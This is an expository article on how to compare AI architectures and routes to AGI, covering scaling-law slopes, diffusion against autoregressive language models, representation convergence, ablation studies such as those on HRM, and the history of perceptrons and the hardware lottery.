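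The slope differed much more between tasks. Ten times as much data halved the error in speech recognition but lowered it by only 14% in word prediction. Part of this difference may come from how researchers count errors. For the same image networks, the slope was 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when any of five guesses could be right.

Hestness and colleagues suspected that the slope depends on the problem or the data. One theory, which *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) cites, derives the scaling law from the number of dimensions in which the data vary. For example, a network might treat each new case like the nearest example it has seen. If the examples lie along a line, having ten times as many shrinks the gaps between them to a tenth. If they fill a square, the gaps shrink to about a third, and in ten dimensions to about four-fifths. With n examples in d dimensions,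 the gaps are proportional to n^(-1/d). If the error is proportional to the gap, the exponent is 1/d, whatever the network's design.

The evidence for a common slope is limited because both word-prediction designs were recurrent networks with a fixed-size memory. Gundlach and colleagues later found different slopes for LSTMs and Transformers, but they measured loss against compute instead of data, so the two results do not directly conflict. Hestness and colleagues also suggested that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and then enlarge the best one, but this is safe only if the designs have the same slope.

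### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and compares them by attention. In the early 2020s, most researchers believed that transformers gained more from scale. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, replied that many of the comparisons had used outdated convolutional networks. They trained a newer convolutional family, NFNets, on about 4 billion labelled images and then on ImageNet, and compared the results with published ones for transformers:

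| Network | Type | Computing time before ImageNet (chip-core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change in the final training raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. Without the extra images, the best accuracy for an NFNet had been 86.8%, so the additional training affected accuracy far more than the choice between the two designs.

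The comparison is not perfectly even, because the transformers had trained on slightly fewer images, and Smith and colleagues had to estimate how long the transformers would take to train on the same chips, for which the NFNets were optimised. They also limit their conclusion to "sensibly designed" networks, meaning those that can represent complicated functions and pass the error signal back through their layers stably. Many proposed AGI designs do not meet this condition or do not use such a signal at all.

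Convolutional networks had also adopted features of transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) changed a standard convolutional network step by step, following choices that transformer designers had made, until it competed well with transformers. The two designs performed similarly partly because they now had more features in common.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained over 600 networks to recognise objects, on training sets ranging from one image per category to a full dataset. They then tested how well each network's internal activity predicted recordings from the visual areas of primate brains, and how closely its mistakes resembled those of primates.

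When trained on few images, standard convolutional networks scored much better than vision transformers, and a recurrent design, which feeds its activity back into itself, scored better still. The differences shrank as the number of training images grew. This is the expected effect of inductive bias, because a transformer can learn from enough examples what is built into a convolutional network.

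However, the networks' score for predicting primate brain activity levelled off at about 0.48 out of 1, while their behaviour score, which measures how closely their mistakes match those of primates, kept rising. This is modest evidence that more than one mechanism can produce the same behaviour.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and base each on the ones before it. A diffusion language model starts with a stretch of blanks or random tokens and fills it in over several passes. In the most common version, the model learns to predict hidden tokens in a text from the tokens on both sides. Diffusion models can write faster because they can fill in several tokens at once.

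LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size on 15 standard tasks, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025). It still performed worse than the stronger autoregressive models Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, according to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026).

An earlier study had estimated that diffusion models need about 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive ones to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this figure:

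| Diffusion model | Compute needed, compared with an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Standard design, usual estimate of loss | 17.8 times |
| Same models, exact loss | 12.8 times |
| Improved design, blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Improved design, blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Improved design, blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The first improvement came only from a change in how the models were measured. The usual estimate assumes that the model fills in the blanks in a random order, but in practice it starts with the tokens it is most confident about. The later improvements came from changes to the design, including writing text in blocks from left to right. A diffusion model with blocks of one token would just predict the next token, so the gap narrowed partly because the diffusion models became more like autoregressive ones.

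The slopes were almost the same, with an exponent of 0.062 for the autoregressive models and between 0.062 and 0.066 for the diffusion models. Even if the largest difference is real, the two curves would not cross until about 10^37 FLOP, and the fitted runs stopped at 10^20. Over any realistic range, the choice between the two methods changes the compute needed to reach a given loss by a roughly constant factor.

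The comparison changes when text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes experiments that trained models repeatedly on the same limited text. The autoregressive models were ahead at first but soon stopped improving, and with enough compute the diffusion models overtook them. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same crossover. In its largest test, a diffusion model overtook an autoregressive one after the equivalent of about 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python code.

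Hiding different words on each pass may explain this advantage. There are over 1,000 ways to hide some of the words in a ten-word sentence, so a model can get many different exercises from the same text. But autoregressive models can also train on damaged text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) concludes that they can learn as much from limited data, or more, if their developers add random noise and penalise large connection strengths during training. Ni and colleagues found that noise helped but did not close the gap. The disagreement matters because developers may run short of good text within a few years.

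Engineers can also convert an autoregressive model into a diffusion model. Google made DiffusionGemma by training Gemma 4 to fill in blocks of 256 tokens. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) reports that this took less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training, and that the result can still write one token at a time with only slightly worse performance. DiffusionGemma writes about three and a half times as fast as a Gemma 4 model of the same size but does worse on every quality test, according to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*. Because DiffusionGemma started from a trained autoregressive model, it is poor evidence that diffusion could have reached this level on its own.

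### Equal scores and different abilities

Two models can have similar average scores and still be good at different things. The startup Inception Labs compared its diffusion model, Mercury 2, with other fast models. These are its figures for Mercury 2 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, from The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*:

| Test | Mercury 2 | GPT-5 Mini |
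|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 74 | 80 |
| Programming | 67 | 69 |
| Scientific programming | 38 | 41 |
| Following instructions | 71 | 71 |
| Competition mathematics | 91 | 48 |
| Customer service with tools | 53 | 71 |
| Average | 66 | 63 |

Mercury 2 and GPT-5 Mini have similar average scores, but Mercury 2 is far better at competition mathematics and GPT-5 Mini is far better at customer service. We can't tell how much of this difference comes from diffusion, because the two companies also used different data and training.

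The results of a test with lines of poetry are more closely connected to the design. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o could supply the next line 83% of the time but the previous line only 34% of the time. The diffusion model LLaDA scored 49% and 42%. The smaller gap makes sense because LLaDA was trained to fill in words in any order. But *DiffER* (2026) reports that diffusion models also did worse at recalling facts in the reverse of the order they had learned, and concludes that the training data and method have to change as well as the design.

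AGI requires breadth, so gaps in performance matter more than the average. Models with equal loss can also have such gaps, as three of Tay and colleagues' models did.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks that perform equally well might also work in similar ways internally. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks get better, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if their designs and kinds of training data differ. They expect networks to converge on a single statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind the things we see.

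A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. The numbers themselves mean different things in different networks, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar:

1. Give both networks the same set of pictures.
2. For each picture, find the ten others that the first network represents most similarly, and do the same for the second network.
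3. Count how many pictures are in both groups of ten, and divide by ten.
4. Average the result over all the pictures.

If the groups typically share four pictures, the score is 0.4. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers gave the language model captions instead of pictures.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on many tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. Better language models also had representations closer to those of vision models. For example, a model that learns only which colour words occur together in text arranges the colours in roughly the same way as one that learns which colours occur together in pictures.

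Huh and colleagues suggest that training on more tasks pushes networks towards the same representation, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger network is also more likely to be able to represent the best solution. But they acknowledge that networks could converge for less interesting reasons, such as researchers preferring human-like systems or designs that suit the available chips. They also don't expect specialised systems to converge, because a narrow task may allow shortcuts.

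The highest agreement score between vision and language models was 0.16, about 16 times what chance would produce but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was mostly noise.

### What the re-tests found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks, for two reasons. Some measures give higher scores to networks with longer lists of numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the larger networks are more likely to match well by chance.

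Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data, for example by matching pictures with the wrong captions, and measuring how much similarity remained. This correction removed most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the data. The networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even agreement about neighbours depends on how many items there are to choose from. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell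 from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

The vision and language models still agreed on broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed about the same however large the collection was. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the difference. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models agreed less with vision models than the original trend predicted.

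More scale may not remove the mismatch between visual and language representations. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that it comes from the data. They found that vision-language models made fewer mistakes when the two kinds of representation matched better, which suggests that the mismatch affects performance.

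Language models can also represent their inputs similarly and still reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were similar mainly in how they processed their inputs, and were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks with random connection strengths were even more similar than trained ones. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the shared Transformer design rather than from what the models learned about the world.

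### Variants of one route

These results are compatible with the cases in which designs performed differently. The networks that performed alike were mostly well tuned, and they learned by backpropagation from the same or very similar data. Performance differed when one design could not use information that the task required, as probably happened with LSTMs and long texts, or when the learning method provided a poor error signal, as with direct feedback alignment. Design also mattered when data was scarce, which is why convolutional networks did better with few images.

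Convolutional networks and vision transformers are best seen as variants of one route, because they would fail for many of the same reasons. A shortage of labelled images or a general limit on what backpropagation can learn would hold back both. Diffusion and autoregressive language models are also close variants, although diffusion may cope better with a shortage of text. If language models needed a different kind of long-term memory, switching to diffusion would probably not provide it.

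Similarity between networks is also weaker evidence for a single best solution than similarity between bird and mammal brains. Birds and mammals seem to have evolved their circuits for complex cognition separately, whereas the networks share training methods, data and chips, and their designers read one another's papers.

None of these comparisons included a symbolic reasoner or a population of evolving programs. Such systems might need far more compute than neural networks or stop improving much sooner, but similar performance between two neural networks is hardly any evidence about that. The similarity shows that researchers have some freedom in how they design a network, but not whether they could do without backpropagation or large collections of human data.

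## How to compare competing approaches

Past failures suggest several checks that researchers can apply to a new design before they spend heavily on it.

### Equal compute, equal tuning, several sizes

Because curves can cross, researchers should train competing designs at several sizes, over at least two or three orders of magnitude of compute, and compare how fast they improve. This is practical because small runs use little compute. If data grows in step with model size, compute grows with the square of the size. One run with a billion parameters therefore uses about as much compute as 1,000 runs with 34 million, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

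Designs with equal numbers of parameters can use very different amounts of compute. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a small reasoning network with the same number of parameters. In each cycle, one version ran its lower layers twice and the other ran them 12 times. If the second version had performed better, the extra compute could have been the reason.

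The same experiment shows why one run per design is not enough. In the first pair of runs, the two versions got 60.6% and 60.3% of the symbols right, which looks like a tie. When the researchers repeated the training with different random choices, the scores were 58.1% and 42.4%.

Equal tuning is the condition researchers most often neglect. Before training, they must choose settings such as the learning rate, and a poor choice can make a good design look bad. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried different numbers of settings at each model size. They saw no scaling law with four settings, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256.

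Small models need the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings has a 72% chance of missing all the good ones at the smaller size (0.921^4), but only 27% at the larger. The small models then look worse than they are, and the curve of loss against model size looks too steep. If an inventor tries 200 settings for a new design and four for its rival, the measured difference between them may reflect little more than the difference in tuning effort.

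### Fitting a curve and extending it

To fit a power law to the results, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Train each design at each size with many settings, and keep the lowest loss.
2. Guess the floor, E, and subtract it from every loss.
3. Plot the logarithm of what remains against the logarithm of compute. If the power law holds, the points lie near a straight line with slope −a.
4. Try other values of E and keep the one that gives the best fit.
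5. Use the curve to predict the loss of a larger model, then train that model and check.

A fuller version of the law separates the number of parameters, p, from the amount of data, d:

L = E + B·p^(-b) + D·d^(-k)

Training takes about 6pd FLOP. With the best division of compute between p and d, the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute, with exponent bk/(b + k). If b and k are both 0.3, for example, the exponent is 0.15.

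The floor causes most of the trouble when someone extends the curve, because small models are still far above it. These two invented curves fit nearly the same measurements:

| Compute | 1.5 + 2·C^(-0.1) | 2 + 1.515·C^(-0.147) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.39 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.82 | 2.10 |

If the experiments stop at 100, the curves never differ by more than 0.02, which random variation between runs could easily hide. At 100 million they differ by 0.28, and the gap approaches 0.5, the difference between the two floors. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Their curves predicted accurately across about one order of magnitude in model size, but beyond that, separate samples of runs gave widely different floors.

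They also tested their method on where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers keep the internal numbers in a manageable range, and can go after each main calculation (post-norm) or before it (pre-norm). Pre-norm improved faster over the sizes they tested. Post-norm eventually overtook it when they extended the curves with a separate floor for each design, but not when they used a shared floor. They chose pre-norm because it performed better at the sizes they had measured and was much easier to tune. That was a sensible choice, though post-norm could still overtake it at a much larger scale.

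### From lower loss to better abilities

A design with lower loss than its competitors can still do worse on the tasks people care about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

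Even the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a result. For one question-answering test, the researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text. One collection seemed better when they measured loss on web text, and the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Another test showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in a set with a wider range of losses.

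The 2026 paper argues, more optimistically, that models with equal loss have similar abilities if their training data is the same. Pre-norm and post-norm transformers did follow a common trend on several easy tests, but those two designs are nearly identical. Tay and colleagues trained less similar designs on the same text and found very different abilities at equal loss. Researchers comparing designs that differ a lot should measure abilities directly at every size.

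### Removing the part that gets the credit

A design may also succeed for a different reason from the one its inventors give. Researchers can check this with an ablation, removing the supposedly decisive part or replacing it with something ordinary to see whether they still get the same result. Otherwise they may spend years scaling up a part that wasn't responsible for the success.

A good example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang, Li and colleagues based on the idea that different areas of the brain work at different speeds (*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2025). A fast module updates its state several times, then a slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point. An outer loop feeds the resulting state back in for further refinement, and a learned signal determines when to stop.

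HRM had 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples, without any general text. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model. They also reported that HRM more than doubled the score of an ordinary transformer. But that transformer lacked both the two-speed hierarchy and the learned stopping signal, so the comparison couldn't show which of them mattered.

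The ARC Prize Foundation ran the missing tests, which it describes in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, so its ability was real. The foundation then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with a transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points or less |
| Add one round of refinement where there was none | Rises by 13 points |
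| Use eight rounds in place of one | Doubles |
| Train only on examples from the 400 tasks in the test | Falls from 41% to 31% |

The hierarchy had attracted most of the attention but contributed little. Even HRM's 5-point lead over the transformer may be partly due to its using more compute. The outer loop contributed much more, mainly by improving training. Even when answering in a single pass, a model trained with refinement scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it.

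The last row of the table shows a limit on what HRM had learned. HRM trained on the solved examples for the tasks it would later face, but not on the test answers. Each puzzle came with an identifying code, and HRM learned what to do when given that code, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that a simpler successor's accuracy fell to zero when researchers replaced its puzzle codes with blank or random ones.

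Later experiments support the foundation's main finding. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a version without the slow module performed about as well as the original. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes a design that reuses its layers differently, and repeated rounds of training on the same puzzle again seem to be a main source of its performance. The removal tests helped others find the useful idea in HRM.

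Removing one part at a time can still mislead. If either of two parts can do the same job, removing just one changes nothing, and researchers might conclude that neither matters. If the parts need each other, as under cognitive synergy, removing either may ruin the system, and each will seem responsible for all of its performance. Researchers should remove important parts together as well as separately, and retune the system each time.

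### Naming the bottleneck in advance

A design's supporters should also predict which resource will grow fastest as tasks get larger. This helps them avoid the mistake of the people who built early theorem provers and relied on faster machines to overcome exponential growth. Doubling the task size twice often reveals the pattern. If tasks of size 10, 20 and 40 take 1, 4 and 16 seconds, the time grows with the square of the size, and a task of size 80 should take about a minute. If the time instead doubles with each unit of size, the three tasks take 1 second, 17 minutes and 34 years.

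The scarce resource can be something other than computing time, such as human labour for Cyc or, possibly, the parameters in HRM's table of puzzle codes. According to Neri and colleagues, the table in the official setup contains about 449 million parameters, on top of the 27 million in the network. The training set had 960 tasks, so the table uses about 467,000 parameters per task, including the altered copies of each one. At that rate, a million tasks would need 467 billion. HRM's developers might avoid this by showing the network the solved examples directly. They told ARC Prize that this had worked well on larger datasets but worse than the codes on the small ARC set.

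Supporters should also state what result would make them abandon the design, so that they can't answer every failure by asking for a larger model. They should name a task, a budget and a margin, as in "We will stop if our design still needs more compute than a well-tuned transformer to reach the same loss when both are 100 times larger." Someone who expects a sudden jump from cognitive synergy should specify which components must be in place and how large the jump will be.

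An experiment must also be able to detect success. Neri and colleagues wanted to know whether an extra level of nesting improved HRM and two similar designs, but they had only a small training budget. For one of the similar designs, whose developers had reported a score of 44.6%, neither the original nor the version with the extra level solved any of the 419 test puzzles in its first two attempts. This result couldn't show which version was better, so the researchers left the question open. They propose a follow-up in which the original design solves enough puzzles to make the comparison informative. They would run it repeatedly and decide beforehand which results would support the idea, weaken it or leave it unresolved.

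### Milestones for different routes

Loss curves and removal tests work best for designs that attempt the same tasks. A logic program that answers questions and a robot that learns to grasp objects may have no task in common, so researchers have looked for milestones that suit both.

Adams and colleagues drew up a roadmap after a 2009 workshop in Tennessee. They placed milestones across a landscape of human development, from infancy to adulthood. Researchers could cross this landscape by "multiple alternative routes". One milestone was for a system to learn many video games, including some its developers had never seen. Others were to learn in a real or virtual preschool and to pass schoolchildren's reading tests.

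Adams and colleagues set no order for the abilities because a fixed order would have favoured one group of researchers. Builders of learning robots usually start with perception and movement, whereas builders of logical systems start with language and inference. Adams and colleagues also allowed a simple substitute, or even a person, to stand in for an ability that a system lacked, such as vision. This lets researchers test an unfinished system, but it hides the difficulty of making the real parts work together.

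Gruetzemacher and Paradice report in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* that the organisers were disappointed with the result. They had hoped for a single clear route but found many, and it was hard to tell at the start which would be easiest. Participants also disagreed about the direction because each preferred the roadmap that suited their own system.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice propose mapping the paths to AGI as a lattice, with one layer for technologies and another for milestones. Ideally, 15 to 20 experts would build it in four half-day sessions. One group would work forwards from current technology and another backwards from different visions of AGI. The groups would then join their halves and vote on what to keep. The map could show that several routes depend on the same missing technology. However, it would be based on expert opinion, so it couldn't establish that a path is feasible.

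*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's measurement framework, divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

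A system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same range of tests for each of ten faculties, under the same conditions. The result is a profile that gives the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This profile would show a complete lack of memory, which an average could hide. Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is also a demanding standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5^10) would meet it, though more people would in reality because the faculties overlap.

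The framework measures what a system can do, regardless of how it works, which makes it fair to different designs. But researchers still lack good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. A profile also describes a system at one moment, so it can't be used to determine whether the design will keep improving. Researchers would need profiles of the same design at several sizes, along with the resources each version used.

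### Special-purpose systems

Critics can argue that a special-purpose system could pass any such milestone. A programmer could store the answers to any fixed list of questions. A team could write a separate program for each skill on a fixed list and add a switch to choose between them. Hawkins (2025) notes in *Improving AGI Evaluation* that people have long been able to game the measures AI researchers use.

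A system can't rely on stored answers if the test tasks are hidden, and writing a separate program for each task takes more work when the tasks are varied. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private questions in many formats, with an independent organisation to check both the tests and the results. Hawkins suggests withholding whole areas of knowledge from training. A developer could train a system only on material from before the Bitcoin white paper and see whether it can use the earlier research to solve the problem the paper solved. The developer could also remove every text on a subject in one language from the training data, then ask the system to write a textbook on that subject in that language.

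These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Developers can practise on tasks that resemble the hidden ones, as they apparently did with ARC-AGI. They would also find it hard to prove that a huge training collection contains none of the withheld material. Still, each new kind of unfamiliar task makes a collection of special tricks less likely to succeed. A system that passed them all, and learned new skills as people do, would meet the definition of AGI even if its internal workings looked like a collection of tricks.

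### An imaginary design

Suppose a start-up announces Sketchpad, a small network that works out puzzles on a grid-shaped memory and then checks its answer against the solved examples. It solves 45 of 100 visual puzzles, while a transformer with the same number of parameters solves 36.

With only 100 puzzles, the 9-point lead has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be luck. Independent researchers write 1,000 new puzzles, which cuts the standard error to about 2 points. They then discover that Sketchpad used three times as much compute as the transformer, and that its inventors had tried 200 settings for it but only four for the transformer. They correct both differences, and finally try some kinds of puzzle that neither system has seen:

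| Test | Sketchpad | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 puzzles | 45% | 36% |
| 1,000 new puzzles | 44% | 37% |
| Same puzzles, equal compute and tuning | 44% | 41% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of puzzle | 20% | 19% |

Next they train both designs at three sizes over a thousandfold range of compute. To match Sketchpad's loss, the transformer needs twice as much compute at the smallest size, 1.4 times as much at the middle one and 1.05 times as much at the largest. If this trend continues, the transformer will overtake Sketchpad at about twice the largest scale tested. Repeated fits put the crossover anywhere from that scale to 100 times beyond it, so only a larger run could locate it.

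The memory also has a bottleneck, because it compares every cell of the grid with every other. A 10 by 10 grid needs about 10,000 comparisons, and a 100 by 100 grid needs about 100 million. The inventors reply that the memory is worth the extra computation. They agree in advance to give it up if replacing it with ordinary layers lowers the score by less than 3 points on a test of 5,000 puzzles, which is enough puzzles to reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

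Replacing the grid memory lowers the score by 1 point, while removing the checking step lowers it by 8. Adding the checking step to the transformer raises its score by 6 points. The inventors should therefore drop the grid memory, and someone should test the checking step in larger transformers. These results don't justify a large training run for Sketchpad as a route to AGI, because the puzzles mostly test reasoning and problem solving, and Sketchpad's lead nearly vanished on unfamiliar puzzles.

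## Why good designs get dropped, and how to divide effort among approaches

Checks like these help researchers avoid spending heavily on a bad design, but researchers can also drop a good one. Many gave up on neural networks around 1970. Interest revived in the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until about 2012. These networks are now the core of the leading route to AGI.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

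The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. A perceptron uses two stages to test whether a picture fits a pattern. First, many simple detectors each take part of the picture as input and output 1 or 0. Then the perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold but not the detectors.

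Some very easy tasks are impossible for such a machine. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if they differ. Each detector looks at one input, the weights are u and v, and the threshold is t. The four possible cases require the following:

- Inputs 1 and 0 (yes): u > t
- Inputs 0 and 1 (yes): v > t
- Inputs 0 and 0 (no): 0 ≤ t
- Inputs 1 and 1 (no): u + v ≤ t

The first two lines imply that u + v is more than 2t. Since t is not negative, u + v is also more than t, which contradicts the last line. So no weights work, and no amount of training can find them. A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first.

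In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that similar limits apply to more interesting tasks. For example, if each detector covers only a small area, no perceptron can always detect whether a figure is in one piece. To see why, imagine three long horizontal lines, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece only if one link goes up and the other goes down, because otherwise the top or bottom line is loose.

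Suppose the threshold is 0 and the total for the first figure is −1. To get the next two figures right, moving either link must add more than 1, so let each move add 2:

| Left link | Right link | In one piece? | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | No | −1 | No (right) |
| Bottom | Top | Yes | +1 | Yes (right) |
| Top | Bottom | Yes | +1 | Yes (right) |
| Bottom | Bottom | No | +3 | Yes (wrong) |

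No detector covers both ends, so moving the left link changes the perceptron's weighted sum by the same amount wherever the right link is. The perceptron must therefore misclassify at least one of the four figures.

On a grid of 100 by 100 points, bigger detectors would help only if each one looked at many hundreds of points. An ordinary program can solve the same problem by moving around the picture step by step and storing just two locations.

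Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons. They said the machines usually did well on very simple problems but much worse on harder ones, and that making them larger seldom helped much. They saw no value in experiments that ignored the limits that would appear when a small model was enlarged to a useful size.

### What other people concluded

Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks had no future. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, replied that it had shown "something much less than this". The theorems covered one class of networks, and more than half of the book described things perceptrons could do surprisingly well. But he admitted that the book had misleadingly presented this class as central to the approach. He also admitted to some hostility, partly because he thought money and researchers' time were being wasted on perceptrons.

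Scepticism about deeper networks was more reasonable in 1969 than it looks now. The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* point out that nobody then knew an efficient way to train them. Deeper networks were workable in principle, but a person could set the weights of a two-layer network by hand only for toy problems. Sceptics were wrong, however, to treat the lack of a known training method as evidence that none existed.

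Money and status probably helped this reading spread. Mikel Olazaran, who studied the history of the dispute, argues that this reading became the official version because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach, with its own system for allocating resources. Researchers closer to the work disagreed much more about what the theorems meant.

Papert remained doubtful when neural networks returned in the 1980s. A network with an extra layer had needed 2,232 training repetitions to learn to tell whether two inputs differ, although there are only four possible cases. He complained that all the new results came from toy problems and warned that networks "scale very badly". He was right that small demonstrations proved little, but later networks scaled very well. If no one has shown that a design will scale, that is only weak evidence that it will fail.

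### What had changed by 2012

Most of the necessary ideas were decades old by 2012. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces backpropagation to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. Researchers had deep convolutional networks by 1982 and were training them with backpropagation in 1989.

One thing neural networks lacked in the 1980s and 1990s was suitable chips. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying big grids of numbers. The processors of the time handled instructions one at a time and had to fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips could do many multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, according to Hooker, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

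A lack of data also held back good designs. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* explains that researchers could not demonstrate the power of the older ideas until they had large datasets and powerful computers. ImageNet supplied the pictures.

Training methods had also improved, and *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* lists two of the new techniques, ReLU and dropout. Many older networks used units whose response levelled off for strong inputs. In a common version, each unit multiplied the error signal by at most 0.25 as the signal passed back through it, so after ten layers the signal could shrink to about a millionth of its size (0.25^10). A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged, so an active unit does not shrink the signal. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network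 cannot rely too heavily on any few of them. In 2012 the deep network AlexNet combined these ingredients and won the ImageNet contest.

Nobody knows how much time the field lost by dropping neural networks. Hooker reports that processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so a training run that took a day in 2010 would have taken nearly three years in 1980. At that speed, more enthusiasm in the 1970s could not have produced AlexNet. But Papert pointed out that the neural network demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970. Researchers might have learned to train small multi-layer networks up to 15 years earlier, which would have given chip designers a reason to build for them sooner.

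### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost out this way for decades. Symbolic AI did better, partly because the languages LISP and Prolog made it easy to write logical rules, while neural-network researchers had to write much of their code in lower-level languages. Even the special AI computers of the 1980s were mostly better suited to logic programs.

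Today neural networks have the advantage, but only if they use standard operations. In *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) describe their experience with capsule networks, a design for recognising images. A capsule is a group of units that represents a part of an object, along with details such as its angle. Capsules "vote" on which larger object their parts belong to. The aim was to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of parts better than ordinary convolutional networks do.

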